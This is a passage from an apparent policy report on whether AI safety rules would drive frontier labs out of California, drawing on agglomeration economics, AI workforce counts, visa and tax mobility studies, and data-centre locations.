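The estimate is very imprecise, and the index measures only how concentrated an industry is. Ederington and colleagues note that an industry can be concentrated for some local reason unrelated to firms benefiting from each other. The study also measures trade between countries, and net imports can rise because American plants shrink and foreign ones grow, without any company moving.

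Reverse causation is another difficulty, because governments may go easier on industries already under pressure from abroad. The data will then show little connection between strict rules and lost production. Ederington and colleagues report that an earlier version of Levinson and Taylor's *Unmasking the pollution haven effect* accounted for this and found significant, economically meaningful effects. The record on AI has the same problem, since California enacted only the milder of its two bills.

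Firms with several sites can respond by shifting work between them, which is easier than moving. Curtis, Miao and colleagues studied the US Clean Air Act over twenty years by linking regulated plants to unregulated plants of the same firm. Firms with more than one plant made roughly 80% of the output in the regulated industries, so production could shift between existing sites. A frontier lab that reassigns a project from San Francisco to an existing London office pays far less than the full M.

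### Where the theory fits very large firms badly

In Baldwin and Krugman's model, each firm is too small to affect the cluster by leaving. Their threshold is the point at which one firm would gain by moving while all the others stay. A frontier lab with thousands of employees is a sizeable part of its cluster. If it moved and most of its researchers followed, it would take some of the shared labour market with it, so it would lose less than A implies. The remaining labs would lose part of their rent, which would lower their thresholds too.

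A few large firms could also coordinate a move. Ederington and colleagues mention that an industry might gain by moving together even though no single firm would gain by going first. Thousands of small manufacturers would struggle to arrange that, whereas the heads of four labs could easily discuss it. But the labs are fierce rivals, and each might prefer to stay behind and hire the people who didn't want to go.

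A leader gains less from the spread of ideas than its followers do. A lab with the best training methods has more to lose when an employee takes them to a neighbour, and it may benefit from being farther away. Its A would then consist mostly of easier hiring. Both A and M could change if AI systems took over much of the research.

Large firms can also bargain over the rule itself. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) suggests that clustered firms may have especially strong leverage with local governments. It argues that because the gains from clustering are mostly local, they may matter little for tax competition between countries but a good deal for tax competition within them, possibly to the firms' advantage. The article calls this a strong and possibly overdrawn conjecture. If it is correct, a large agglomeration rent doesn't guarantee that a state can regulate freely,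 because the firms that would lose most by leaving may also be the ones best able to stop the rule.

Finally, an elasticity estimated from 382 industries is an average over many decisions, but only a handful of people decide where the frontier labs go. One founder who dislikes a state's politics may move even if the company loses money by it.

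## Where frontier researchers work and what the clusters add

A lab's agglomeration rent depends on who else works nearby. Frontier labs don't regularly publish how many researchers they have in each city, so estimates of a cluster's size rely on other measures, such as job adverts, online profiles, conference papers or money raised. The San Francisco Bay Area leads the United States on most of these, but its share ranges from about an eighth to four-fifths, depending on the measure.

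### Adverts, profiles and money

California employers posted 170,881 adverts asking for AI skills in 2025, 17.2% of the US total, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Texas had 8.1% and New York 6.6%. The figures come from Lightcast's database of job adverts and include any advert that asks for AI skills, so a Houston hospital's advert for someone who knows machine learning counts as much as a lab's advert for someone to train its next model.

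California's share was above 25% in 2012. A share can fall because other places grow faster, so the decline doesn't mean that jobs left the state. AI adverts kept rising as a proportion of all job adverts in California in 2025.

*Mapping the AI economy* (2025), by the Washington think tank Brookings, found that the Bay Area alone had 13% of US AI job adverts. It graded 195 metropolitan areas on 14 measures of talent, innovation and business adoption, and put only San Francisco and San Jose, the two halves of the Bay Area, in its top tier. The next tier had 28 "Star Hubs". A later Brookings article, *AI seems everywhere but regional readiness is uneven*, reported that 30 metropolitan areas had two-thirds of all AI job adverts.

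LinkedIn profiles give a similar share. The property firm CBRE uses LinkedIn data to count technology workers with AI skills. *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026) reports 98,699 of them in the Bay Area in June 2026. New York had 67,949, Seattle 41,591 and Dallas-Fort Worth 29,840. The Bay Area's number is about 13% of the 751,000 counted across the United States and Canada in CBRE's *Which markets have the most Tech Talent specializing in Artificial Intelligence?* (2026).

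CBRE counted 61,497 AI workers in the Bay Area in 2024 and 76,079 in 2025. Over the following year, the Bay Area gained more than 20,000, an increase of about 30%. The total for the two countries together grew 45%, so the Bay Area's share fell from roughly 14.7% to 13.1%. Some of the growth everywhere probably came from people who already had a job and added AI to their profile.

The Bay Area's wider technology workforce, by contrast, has shrunk. The Next Web's *New York has more tech workers than San Francisco for the first time* reports from the same CBRE survey that the region has lost 23,900 technology jobs since 2022, while New York has gained 30,640 and overtaken it. A headline about technology workers leaving San Francisco can therefore be accurate even while the city's AI workforce is growing quickly.

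Investment is far more concentrated than employment.

| What the source counts | Place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts asking for AI skills, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | California | 17.2% of the US |
| Adverts asking for AI skills, published July 2025 (Brookings) | Bay Area | 13% of the US |
| Technology workers with AI skills, June 2026 (CBRE) | Bay Area | 13% of the US and Canada |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | California | 76% of the US |
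| Venture capital for AI since 2020 (CBRE) | Bay Area | 80% of the US |

Many kinds of employer hire people with AI skills, but few companies can raise billions of dollars to train a model, and most of those that can are in the Bay Area. The investment figures are therefore probably the better guide to where frontier research happens. But they have a serious weakness, because they normally assign a deal to the company's headquarters even if the company spends much of the money on data centres in other states. A few deals also dominate the total. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round, if counted in full, was 18% of California's $218 billion. If OpenAI had changed its headquarters address to Texas beforehand, California's share would have dropped from 76% to 62%, even if no employees had moved.

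Judging by earlier technologies, routine AI work will probably spread sooner than research. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention generative AI jobs will continue to cluster in the same big tech hubs* cites work by the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that over twenty years most disruptive technologies stayed highly concentrated in the places that pioneered them. But middle-wage jobs in a field gradually reach new regions. The falling shares of adverts and profiles fit that pattern.

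### How the Bay Area cluster renews itself

Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, supplied much of the first generation of talent, and CBRE still counts them among the five best US universities for AI. Two Stanford doctoral students founded Google in 1998. In 2011 the company started Google Brain, a neural network research group, with the help of Stanford professor Andrew Ng. In 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

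By then Google had started to lose people to a new lab nearby. Ilya Sutskever left Google Brain to help found OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. Dario Amodei, who had also worked at Google, joined OpenAI and then left with several colleagues to found Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which has an office in Palo Alto. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco in 2025.

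Founders who stay in the area can hire former colleagues without asking them to move. But some founders go elsewhere. Of the eight people who wrote the transformer paper, Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere in Toronto and Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo, though neither company has become a frontier lab.

### Non-compete clauses

California law makes this kind of departure easy. Non-compete clauses in employment contracts bar people from working for a rival for some time after they leave. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a rule that dates from 1872, makes these clauses void, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business. A researcher can therefore leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. Trade secret law still forbids her to take confidential files. In 2017, Google's self-driving unit sued Uber over documents that an engineer had downloaded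 before leaving.

The rule helps the cluster more than it helps any one employer. A lab can hire staff from its rivals, but it also loses staff to them. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe tried to limit such losses by agreeing not to recruit from one another, and in 2015 they settled a lawsuit by employees over the agreement for $415 million.

It is harder to say how much of Silicon Valley's success is explained by California's refusal to enforce most non-competes. The rule probably sped up a cluster that universities and investors had started, since free movement matters most where there are already several good employers. North Dakota and Oklahoma also refuse to enforce most non-competes, and neither has a frontier lab. Seattle, New York and Boston built large AI workforces in states that have enforced them.

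A lab that moved to Texas, where courts enforce reasonable non-competes, could try to use them to stop staff from leaving for competitors. A company with many secrets and few comparable rivals might like that, but researchers who value the freedom to change jobs might not. Since 2024, California law has also treated non-competes as void there regardless of where they were signed, so a Texas lab could have trouble stopping an employee who moved back to San Francisco. Courts in other states may not accept that rule.

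### What a lab pays for and what it gets

Technology workers in the Bay Area earn an average of $195,142 a year, the highest figure in North America according to CBRE. Employers could hire for less elsewhere, so they presumably get something in return for paying this much. A lab that could employ 1,000 such workers for 20% less in another city would save about $39 million a year. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, and even a slight loss of research speed would cancel it out. Frontier researchers earn much more than the average technology worker, so the saving would be larger for them, but still small compared with the value of releasing a model a month earlier.

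High wages don't prove that the cluster makes people more productive, however. Perhaps the best engineers happen to live there and would do equally good work in Austin, in which case a lab that moved to Austin with all its staff would lose almost nothing. But if their output depends on the people around them, including people at other companies, the lab would lose some of that output even if all its staff moved. Headcounts can't separate these explanations. That would require comparing the same people's work before and after they changed cities, or as the cluster around them grew or shrank.

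A lab in Dallas would have to recruit more of its researchers from other cities, at least until other labs followed it. Dallas-Fort Worth has fewer than a third as many AI-skilled workers as the Bay Area, and its employers are less like a frontier lab. CBRE finds that 52% of the Bay Area's AI-skilled workers are in the technology industry, whereas in Dallas a quarter work in professional and business services and a fifth in finance.

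### A second cluster in London

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis and Legg had met at a neuroscience unit of University College London, so here too the university preceded the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, and left it in London. In 2023 Google merged Google Brain into it and put Hassabis in charge. The combined organisation had its headquarters in London and hundreds of people in California. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* says Google DeepMind employs around 2,000 people in the UK.

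American rivals have since opened offices nearby. OpenAI opened its first office abroad in London in 2023, according to UKTN's *OpenAI names London as its next major research hub* (2026). City AM reported that OpenAI had only about 30 researchers there in February 2026, but the company said that month it would make the city its largest research hub outside the United States. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the London staff would "own key components" of its frontier research.

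Two months later OpenAI took its first permanent London office. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* says it has room for 544 people, compared with about 200 current London staff in research, engineering, sales and other work. OpenAI had paused its main British data centre project only a week earlier, so the research office evidently didn't depend on having chips in the same country.

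Anthropic is also expanding in London, where it has just over 200 employees and its new office will have room for up to 800, according to CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026). Around 60 of them are AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). If both companies filled their new offices, they would have 1,344 people in London, about two-thirds of Google DeepMind's present UK workforce. But they may not fill them, and many of the desks will go to people who don't do research.

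London grew without replacing the Bay Area, which added about 37,000 AI-skilled workers between 2024 and 2026 while OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding in London. California regulators are more likely to see labs expand elsewhere than to see an exodus.

A competing state shouldn't expect quick results, however. DeepMind had existed for 13 years when OpenAI arrived in London, and Google had funded it for nine of them. London's researchers also change employers less freely than California's, since English courts enforce non-competes that are reasonable in length and scope. The cluster has still started to produce its own companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, but Suleyman co-founded his next company, Inflection AI, in California.

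### Researchers from China and Europe

Much of the American AI workforce came from abroad, and people who have moved countries once could do so again. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) checked whether Chinese researchers had left. They went back to a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working at US institutions in 2019.

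Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries. That is a loss of about 2.3% a year, during a period that included the pandemic and tighter visa rules. If these 100 people were a random sample of a larger group, the share of that group who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%.

Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still in doctoral or postdoctoral posts. Many had changed employers in those years, typically from a university to a company. They kept working at American institutions, but some may well have moved from Pittsburgh to San Francisco, so the study provides little evidence about movement between states.

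A few departures can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download.

A Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, found that 70.3% of its internationally mobile contributors had ended up in China, including most of the 13 who had spent five or more years in the United States. This is compatible with the Carnegie result because Hoover started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's models and looked back at their careers, so people who stayed in America had little chance of being in the sample. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and followed their careers forward, which is the right design for estimating how many leave. Hoover's more telling figure is that 53.5% of the DeepSeek researchers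 with known affiliations had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, so China can now staff a strong lab largely without recruiting researchers back from abroad.

The supply of new arrivals has changed more than the rate of departure, and even the older conference samples show this. All the figures below originate with the Paulson Institute, a US research organisation, though the 38% comes via KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

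| Share of sampled researchers | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Worked at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | nearly half |
| Took their first degree in China, among those at US institutions | 27% | 38% |

In both years, about 16% of all sampled researchers had studied in China and worked in the United States (the first row multiplied by the last). Chinese graduates as a whole grew from 29% of the sample to nearly half, and most of the increase was in graduates working in China. The proportion of Chinese graduates working in America therefore fell from over half to about a third.

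Europe trains more top researchers than it employs. In the 2019 sample, 17% came from Europe, but only 10% worked there. For more recent years, Stanford HAI uses data from the firm Zeki, which identifies AI authors and inventors outside China by their papers, datasets and models. For 2025, Zeki counts 220,520 in the United States, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in the United Kingdom.

In the same data, America's average net gain from migration fell from 324.6 people in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The chart measures arrivals minus departures, so the fall could reflect fewer people coming, more people leaving, or both. Stanford HAI's summary, however, describes an 89% drop since 2017 in the number of researchers and developers moving to the United States. In 2025 the United Kingdom gained 5.2 people on the same net measure, France was roughly level and Germany lost 2.4.

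The chart labels these figures as 12-month rolling averages. If the averages are monthly, the United States gained about 312 people in 2025, or 0.14% of those already there. A fall in migration on that scale could weaken American labs over a decade, but it would hardly change where the existing workforce lives next year.

### Why the counts don't predict a move

None of these datasets records why people live where they do. The 87 researchers who stayed in the United States may have wanted to be near particular colleagues, earn an American salary, or keep their children in the same school. What they would do if their employer left California depends on the reason. Someone who stays for the colleagues would probably follow the team to Austin, but someone whose husband works at Stanford probably wouldn't, and she could have a new job within weeks because other labs are a short drive away.

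The people who matter most to a frontier lab are also a tiny share of the workforce totals. OpenAI's 30 London researchers would be 0.03% of the Bay Area's AI-skilled workforce. If 30 equally important people left San Francisco together, the loss could set a lab back badly, but CBRE's next count would barely change.

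## What makes researchers move: evidence from visas, taxes and surveys

Headcounts show where researchers live, but not why. Economists can get closer to the reasons by studying natural experiments, in which a rule or lottery changed conditions for some people or firms but not for similar others. If both groups were following the same trend before the change, the change probably caused any gap that opened afterwards. Nobody can make this comparison yet for an affirmative safety requirement on AI, but visa limits and tax rates have changed many times.

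### When a firm can't get visas

The H-1B visa lets a US employer hire a foreigner for a skilled job for three years, renewable once. Congress caps the number of new visas for private companies. In the early 2000s the cap was 195,000 a year, and companies never reached it. It fell to 65,000 in fiscal year 2004, with a later addition of 20,000 for people with graduate degrees, and demand has exceeded the cap every year since.

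In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2020) used this cut to test whether companies hire abroad when they can't bring people to the United States. She linked visa records to confidential government data on 2,263 US multinationals. She measured each firm's exposure as the number of applications it filed in 2001 for permission to employ H-1B workers, divided by its US workforce. The cap wasn't limiting anyone in 2001, so the ratio reflects how many visas firms wanted.

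After the cut to the H-1B cap, firms that depended heavily on H-1B workers increased their foreign employment by 27% more than firms that had filed no applications. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, and the gap widened as the cap became tighter. In a related comparison, each extra percentage point of dependency was associated with 35 to 90 more employees in an average country where a firm operated. The most dependent firms, with at least 1.6 applications per 100 US employees, accounted for the effect. Excluding the fifty largest visa users didn't change the result.

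The cut came shortly after the technology bubble burst, so firms that relied on foreign engineers may have suffered more than others anyway. Glennon's other test largely avoids this problem. In April 2007 and April 2008 the government received so many petitions within days that it chose among them by lottery. The average multinational in her data won 46% of the visas it sought in the first year and 53% in the second, but some firms were much luckier than others. Her estimates from the lotteries are consistent with those from the cut.

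The average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for each visa it was refused, and the most globalised firms hired 0.9. Much of the growth in hiring was in China, India and Canada. Companies could hire directly in India and China, where most H-1B workers come from. Canada probably attracted firms because of its immigration law, since an Indian engineer who couldn't get permission to work in Seattle could often get it for Vancouver. At firms' existing foreign operations, the increase was concentrated in research and development.

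The companies expanded elsewhere but mostly kept their American laboratories. In 2018, after 14 years of a tight visa cap, US multinationals still did 85% of their research spending in the United States.

A visa limit is about as easy to escape as a rule can be, because it applies only to jobs inside the country. Hiring the same person in Toronto avoids it completely (f is 1 in the inequality for when a firm leaves), and a firm that already has an office there pays almost nothing to set up. Even so, the average firm hired abroad for fewer than half of its refused visas. It may have filled the other jobs with Americans or left them empty. Glennon suggests that her estimates may be too low because multinationals could also transfer existing employees from abroad on a different visa, the L-1.

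The data exclude companies that operate only in the United States. Most start-ups are in this group, so they have no foreign office where they could place workers instead. Glennon told a Senate committee that start-ups are more likely to fail when they can't hire immigrants.

### When taxes change

Income tax gives researchers themselves a reason to move, whereas visa limits act on companies. In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2016), Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva used American and European patent records to follow inventors in eight rich countries from 1977. They focused mainly on "superstars", the top 1% of inventors. Their elasticities give the percentage change in the number of superstars in a country for each 1% rise in the share of income they keep after tax.

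The elasticity of the number of superstars with respect to the share of income they keep after tax is about 0.03 for those living in their own country and about 1 for foreigners. If a country with 1,000 superstars of its own and 100 from abroad cut its top tax rate from 50% to 45%, they would keep 55% of their income taxed at that rate instead of 50%, a rise of 10%. The country would then have about three more of its own superstars and ten more foreign ones.

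People who have already left their home country are evidently much easier to move again. This matters for AI because much of the workforce is foreign-born. Glennon cites a 2015 report that 70% of software engineers in Silicon Valley were born abroad.

Akcigit and colleagues also found that inventors at multinationals respond more to tax differences than other inventors do, presumably because they can change country without changing employer. But inventors respond less to a country's tax rate if their employer does a large share of its research there. OpenAI's offices abroad would therefore probably make its staff more responsive to taxes, while its heavy concentration of research in San Francisco would probably make them less responsive.

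Taxes also differ between American states, and moving between them requires no visa. Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, studied the moves of "star scientists", the most prolific patent holders. Their long-run elasticities of mobility are 1.8 for personal income tax, 1.9 for corporate income tax, and −1.7 for the investment tax credit, which lowers a company's tax bill.

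These numbers look larger than the international ones, but the two aren't directly comparable because these describe how many scientists move between two states each year, while Akcigit and colleagues count how many live in a country. If 100 star scientists would otherwise move from Ohio to Texas in a year, making Texas 1% more attractive after tax would raise that to about 102. In an earlier version, based on patents filed between 1976 and 2010, Moretti and Wilson report that the effect is small in the short run.

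Well-paid researchers in San Francisco have a strong tax reason to leave. California taxes income above $1 million at 13.3%, and Texas doesn't tax wages. Someone who earns $3 million could save more than $266,000 a year by working in Austin. Some people leave, but the four labs based in the Bay Area still hire there in large numbers. Many of these researchers seem to value being in the Bay Area cluster more than the tax savings.

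### A tax on a person and a duty on an employer

The 1.8 figure for personal taxes doesn't predict how researchers would respond to a safety rule. A personal tax comes out of a researcher's own pay, and she stops paying it when she moves. Because a safety rule applies to the employer, an engineer at Anthropic would earn the same salary if the company had to publish a framework or pay for an audit, and she would gain nothing by moving to Austin.

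The rule might still affect her indirectly, for example if a long delay to a release reduced the value of her shares or if she disliked the paperwork. She could then look for another job, though any large rival selling in the same market would have the same duties. Other researchers might prefer an employer that has to show its models are safe. Tax studies can't measure that preference, because hardly anyone wants a higher tax bill for its own sake.

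Corporate tax is a better comparison because the employer pays it. When a company operates in several states, each state uses a formula to decide how much of the profit it may tax. Some formulas take into account where the company has its staff and property, while others consider only where it makes its sales.

A hypothetical company makes $1 billion in profit and has 80% of its staff but 10% of its customers in a state with a 10% tax. If the tax formula counts only staff, the state collects $80 million, and the company can reduce that to zero by moving all its staff out. If the formula counts only sales, the state collects $10 million whether or not the staff move.

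Moretti and Wilson found that corporate tax rates had no effect on where star scientists moved in states that based the tax only or mainly on a company's sales there. So companies responded to a tax when moving their scientists would reduce it, and apparently didn't when moving them would make little difference. A market-triggered safety rule reaches a company in the same way as a tax based on sales, and a location-triggered rule works like a tax based on staff.

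That makes this the most useful finding in the tax literature for judging safety rules. It covers small cost differences across many industries, and failing to find an effect doesn't prove there was none. But it fits the theory's prediction for a company that can't avoid a cost by moving. California has taxed most multistate companies by sales alone since 2013, so its corporate tax gives a lab little reason to move research staff away.

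### What researchers say they want

In 2019 Baobao Zhang, Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading AI conference, and 524 of them (17%) responded. The United States was the most popular destination, followed by the United Kingdom, Canada, Switzerland and France. Researchers most often cited professional opportunities as a reason for choosing a country, ahead of lifestyle and culture, the political climate, and personal relationships. Just under half considered immigration policy important.

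Five in six people did not answer, so those who did may have been unusually interested in moving or unusually frustrated with visa offices. Conference authors also include many professors and students, whose reasons for moving may differ from those of frontier lab staff. The ranking is still plausible, and it would explain why researchers accept California's high taxes to be near the best professional opportunities.

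Many more researchers say they are considering a move than actually move. In March 2025 the journal *Nature* asked its readers whether they were considering leaving the United States, and about three-quarters of the more than 1,600 people who answered said yes. The poll was open to anyone, so it has no meaningful response rate. Stanford HAI's migration data still showed slightly more AI researchers and developers arriving in the United States than leaving that year. Most of the Chinese-trained researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed had also stayed.

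Companies overstate their plans in a similar way. In a 2019 survey by the immigration firm Envoy, which Glennon cites, 38% of firms were thinking about expanding to Canada because its immigration policy was more favourable, but only 21% already had an office there. Some of the rest may have opened one since, but firms can consider expanding without committing to it.

### American visas since September 2025

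On 19 September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. Companies could avoid it by hiring foreign students already in the country. Courts then disagreed about whether the President had the power to impose the payment, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026). A judge in Washington upheld it in December, but on 8 June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down as an unauthorised tax, in a case brought by twenty states led by California. The government could keep collecting the payment until 24 July, when an appeals court refused to suspend the Massachusetts ruling.

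Trump extended the $100,000 H-1B fee for another year on 18 September, and on 30 September a federal judge in California also blocked it. The government has appealed that ruling as well, according to *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (Financial Express, 2026). A law firm told Hindustan Times that officials have begun to approve petitions without the fee (*US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*, 2026).

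A December 2025 rule also changed the H-1B lottery, giving better odds to applicants with higher wages. This probably helps the labs, because most frontier researchers earn far more than other H-1B applicants. It also makes it harder for economists to learn from the lottery, because a firm's success no longer depends on luck alone.

White House figures, which Hindustan Times' *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year* (2026) reports, suggest that the two measures together had a large effect:

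| What the White House counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations by the largest IT staffing and outsourcing firms | 24,946 | 2,055 |
| Registrants with at least a US master's degree | 45.1% | 66.1% |

Requests to bring in workers through consulates abroad fell by nearly 97%, and employers made the $100,000 payment for just over 700 petitions in a year. Total registrations fell by nearly 40%, and Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) attributes that drop to the new selection system. The payment and the selection system were introduced within months of each other, so these totals can't show how much each contributed. They also don't show whether the missing workers got jobs in Bengaluru, went to Canada or stayed where they were.

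A frontier lab could easily afford the $100,000 payment. Spread over a three-year visa, it adds about 17% to the average annual salary of a Bay Area technology worker, but only about 3% to the cost of a researcher paid $1 million a year. Outsourcing firms, which pay much less, had far more reason to stop applying.

In August 2026 the government proposed a separate fee of $103,265 that would also cover students already in the United States. The fee would affect the labs' usual recruits, since American firms typically use the visa to hire foreign graduates of American universities. It was still a proposal as of a November update from Pabian Law (2026).

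Two other changes affect the supply of researchers less directly. The Labor Department recently suspended eight companies, including Microsoft and Adobe, from a programme that employers use to sponsor staff for permanent residence. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Strikes Down Fixed Terms For Student, Exchange Visas* (2026) reports that on 16 November a federal judge struck down a rule that would generally have limited foreign students to four years without fresh approval, though American doctorates often take longer.

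This makes it harder to judge the effect of safety laws. Newsom signed SB 53 ten days after Trump announced the $100,000 visa payment, so when OpenAI and Anthropic announced larger London offices the following spring, either measure could have been blamed. Glennon's results make the visa explanation plausible. SB 53 gave the companies almost no reason to hire in London, because it applies to their models wherever their staff work. The companies may also have expanded there just to hire London's researchers.

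### What other countries offer

Several governments have tried to recruit the people whom America turns away. In July 2023 Canada offered H-1B holders open work permits, which let them work for almost any employer. It received 10,000 applications, its limit, within two days. The response shows demand for an alternative to the American system, but it doesn't show how many people would move, because some applicants could have applied only as insurance.

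Later schemes mostly fund academics. The United Kingdom announced a £54 million Global Talent Fund in 2025, and the EU promised €500 million for 2025 to 2027 under the name Choose Europe. Canada followed with C$1.7 billion to attract more than a thousand researchers. China created the K visa for young science and technology graduates, who can apply without a job offer. These budgets and entry rules don't measure how many people came who would otherwise have worked in California. The whole British fund is smaller than the pay package Meta reportedly offered to some individual AI researchers in 2025.

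China's Young Thousand Talents programme offered early-career scientists abroad money and a post if they returned. In 2023 Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang reported in *Science* that its recruits were very good but, as a group, not the most productive of their generation. After returning, they published more than comparable scientists who had stayed overseas, mainly as heads of research teams, because they had more funding and larger teams. Such an offer would probably tempt a talented postdoc more than a senior researcher at OpenAI, who already has funding and a large team.

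### Which of these levers a safety rule resembles

Visa limits and taxes have both changed where skilled people work. How similar a safety rule is to them depends mainly on whether a company could escape the rule by moving the work.

| Lever | How to avoid it | Measured response | Closest kind of safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa limit | Hire the person abroad | 0.4 foreign hires per refused visa; 0.9 at the most globalised firms | Location-triggered |
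| Personal income tax | The researcher moves | Elasticity of 1.8 between US states; about 1 for foreign superstars between countries | None |
| Corporate tax that counts staff | The company moves staff | Elasticity of 1.9, averaged over all states | Location-triggered |
| Corporate tax that counts only sales | Sell less in the state | No effect found | Market-triggered |

The California, New York and Illinois laws are closest to the last row, and nothing in the visa or tax studies suggests that such laws would make many people move.

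A ban on training large models inside California would be more like the visa limit. Going by Glennon's results, Google and Meta would respond most readily, since they already have offices in many countries, and they would begin with new hires. But a lab could avoid the ban without moving its researchers, who can stay in San Francisco and train models on chips in another state, as they mostly do already.

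## Where the chips and data centres are

Researchers in San Francisco can train a model in Indiana because only the chips have to be close together. During a training run, tens of thousands of chips constantly exchange results over very fast links, usually within one building or campus. The researchers can send instructions and read the output over an ordinary internet connection. Most of the American labs' compute is still in the United States, which has roughly three-quarters of the world's total.

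### National shares

Many current estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch works this out from customs records and data on domestic production. Customs records are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

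The American share of new compute is rising. It was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data. China received 18% of the chips by number, but many were weaker models.

*Tomorrow's market today* (2026), by the think tank ECFR, cites an estimate from Bruegel, another think tank, that in 2026 the EU has about 5% of AI computing capacity and the United States about 78%. With China at 10%, that leaves 7% for the Gulf, Britain, Japan, India and everyone else, or 13% using Epoch's figure of 72% for the United States. These estimates don't all measure the same thing, so they give only a rough upper limit on the Gulf's share, which is probably much lower.

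China's share is the hardest to estimate because smugglers falsify customs forms. For instance, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. It estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million.

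Using the two ends of the range instead of the median gives China a total of 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or 9% to 17% of Stanford HAI's worldwide figure of 17.1 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million, but includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. Epoch AI leaves those chips out of its smuggling estimates and notes that US export controls generally permit such rentals. Even if China had 17%, the United States would have about four times as much.

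### The largest sites

Epoch also estimates compute one data centre at a time. Its researchers find sites through news reports and company announcements, then study satellite images, permits and company disclosures. If they know which chips a site has and how many, they calculate its power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise they usually infer the power from visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable. By September 2026 they had covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

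The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). IT power is the power a site can supply to its computing hardware, excluding cooling.

| Site | Company | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceX (xAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) |
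| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | Under 1,531 MW |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | Under 824 MW | 2,263 MW (2028) |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | Under 824 MW | 1,750 MW (2028) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Under 824 MW | 1,632 MW (2028) |

San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, so each of the first three sites can use as much electricity as a large city. Epoch says its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. New Carlisle's capacity is therefore probably between 740 and 1,450 MW, and any of the three could be the largest.

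China has three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in Epoch's July data (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Epoch may have missed others in China. In a note on Epoch's separate data on chip clusters, Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information is public.

Comparing data centres by power alone makes China look closer to the United States than it is. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute. That is 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its compute, so the Huawei site gets well under half as much compute from each megawatt.

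### A tie to the country more than to California

All six sites are outside California. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, the older Memphis site of its rival xAI. Anthropic could move its staff from San Francisco to Austin without moving any chips, so compute gives a lab hardly any reason to stay in California.

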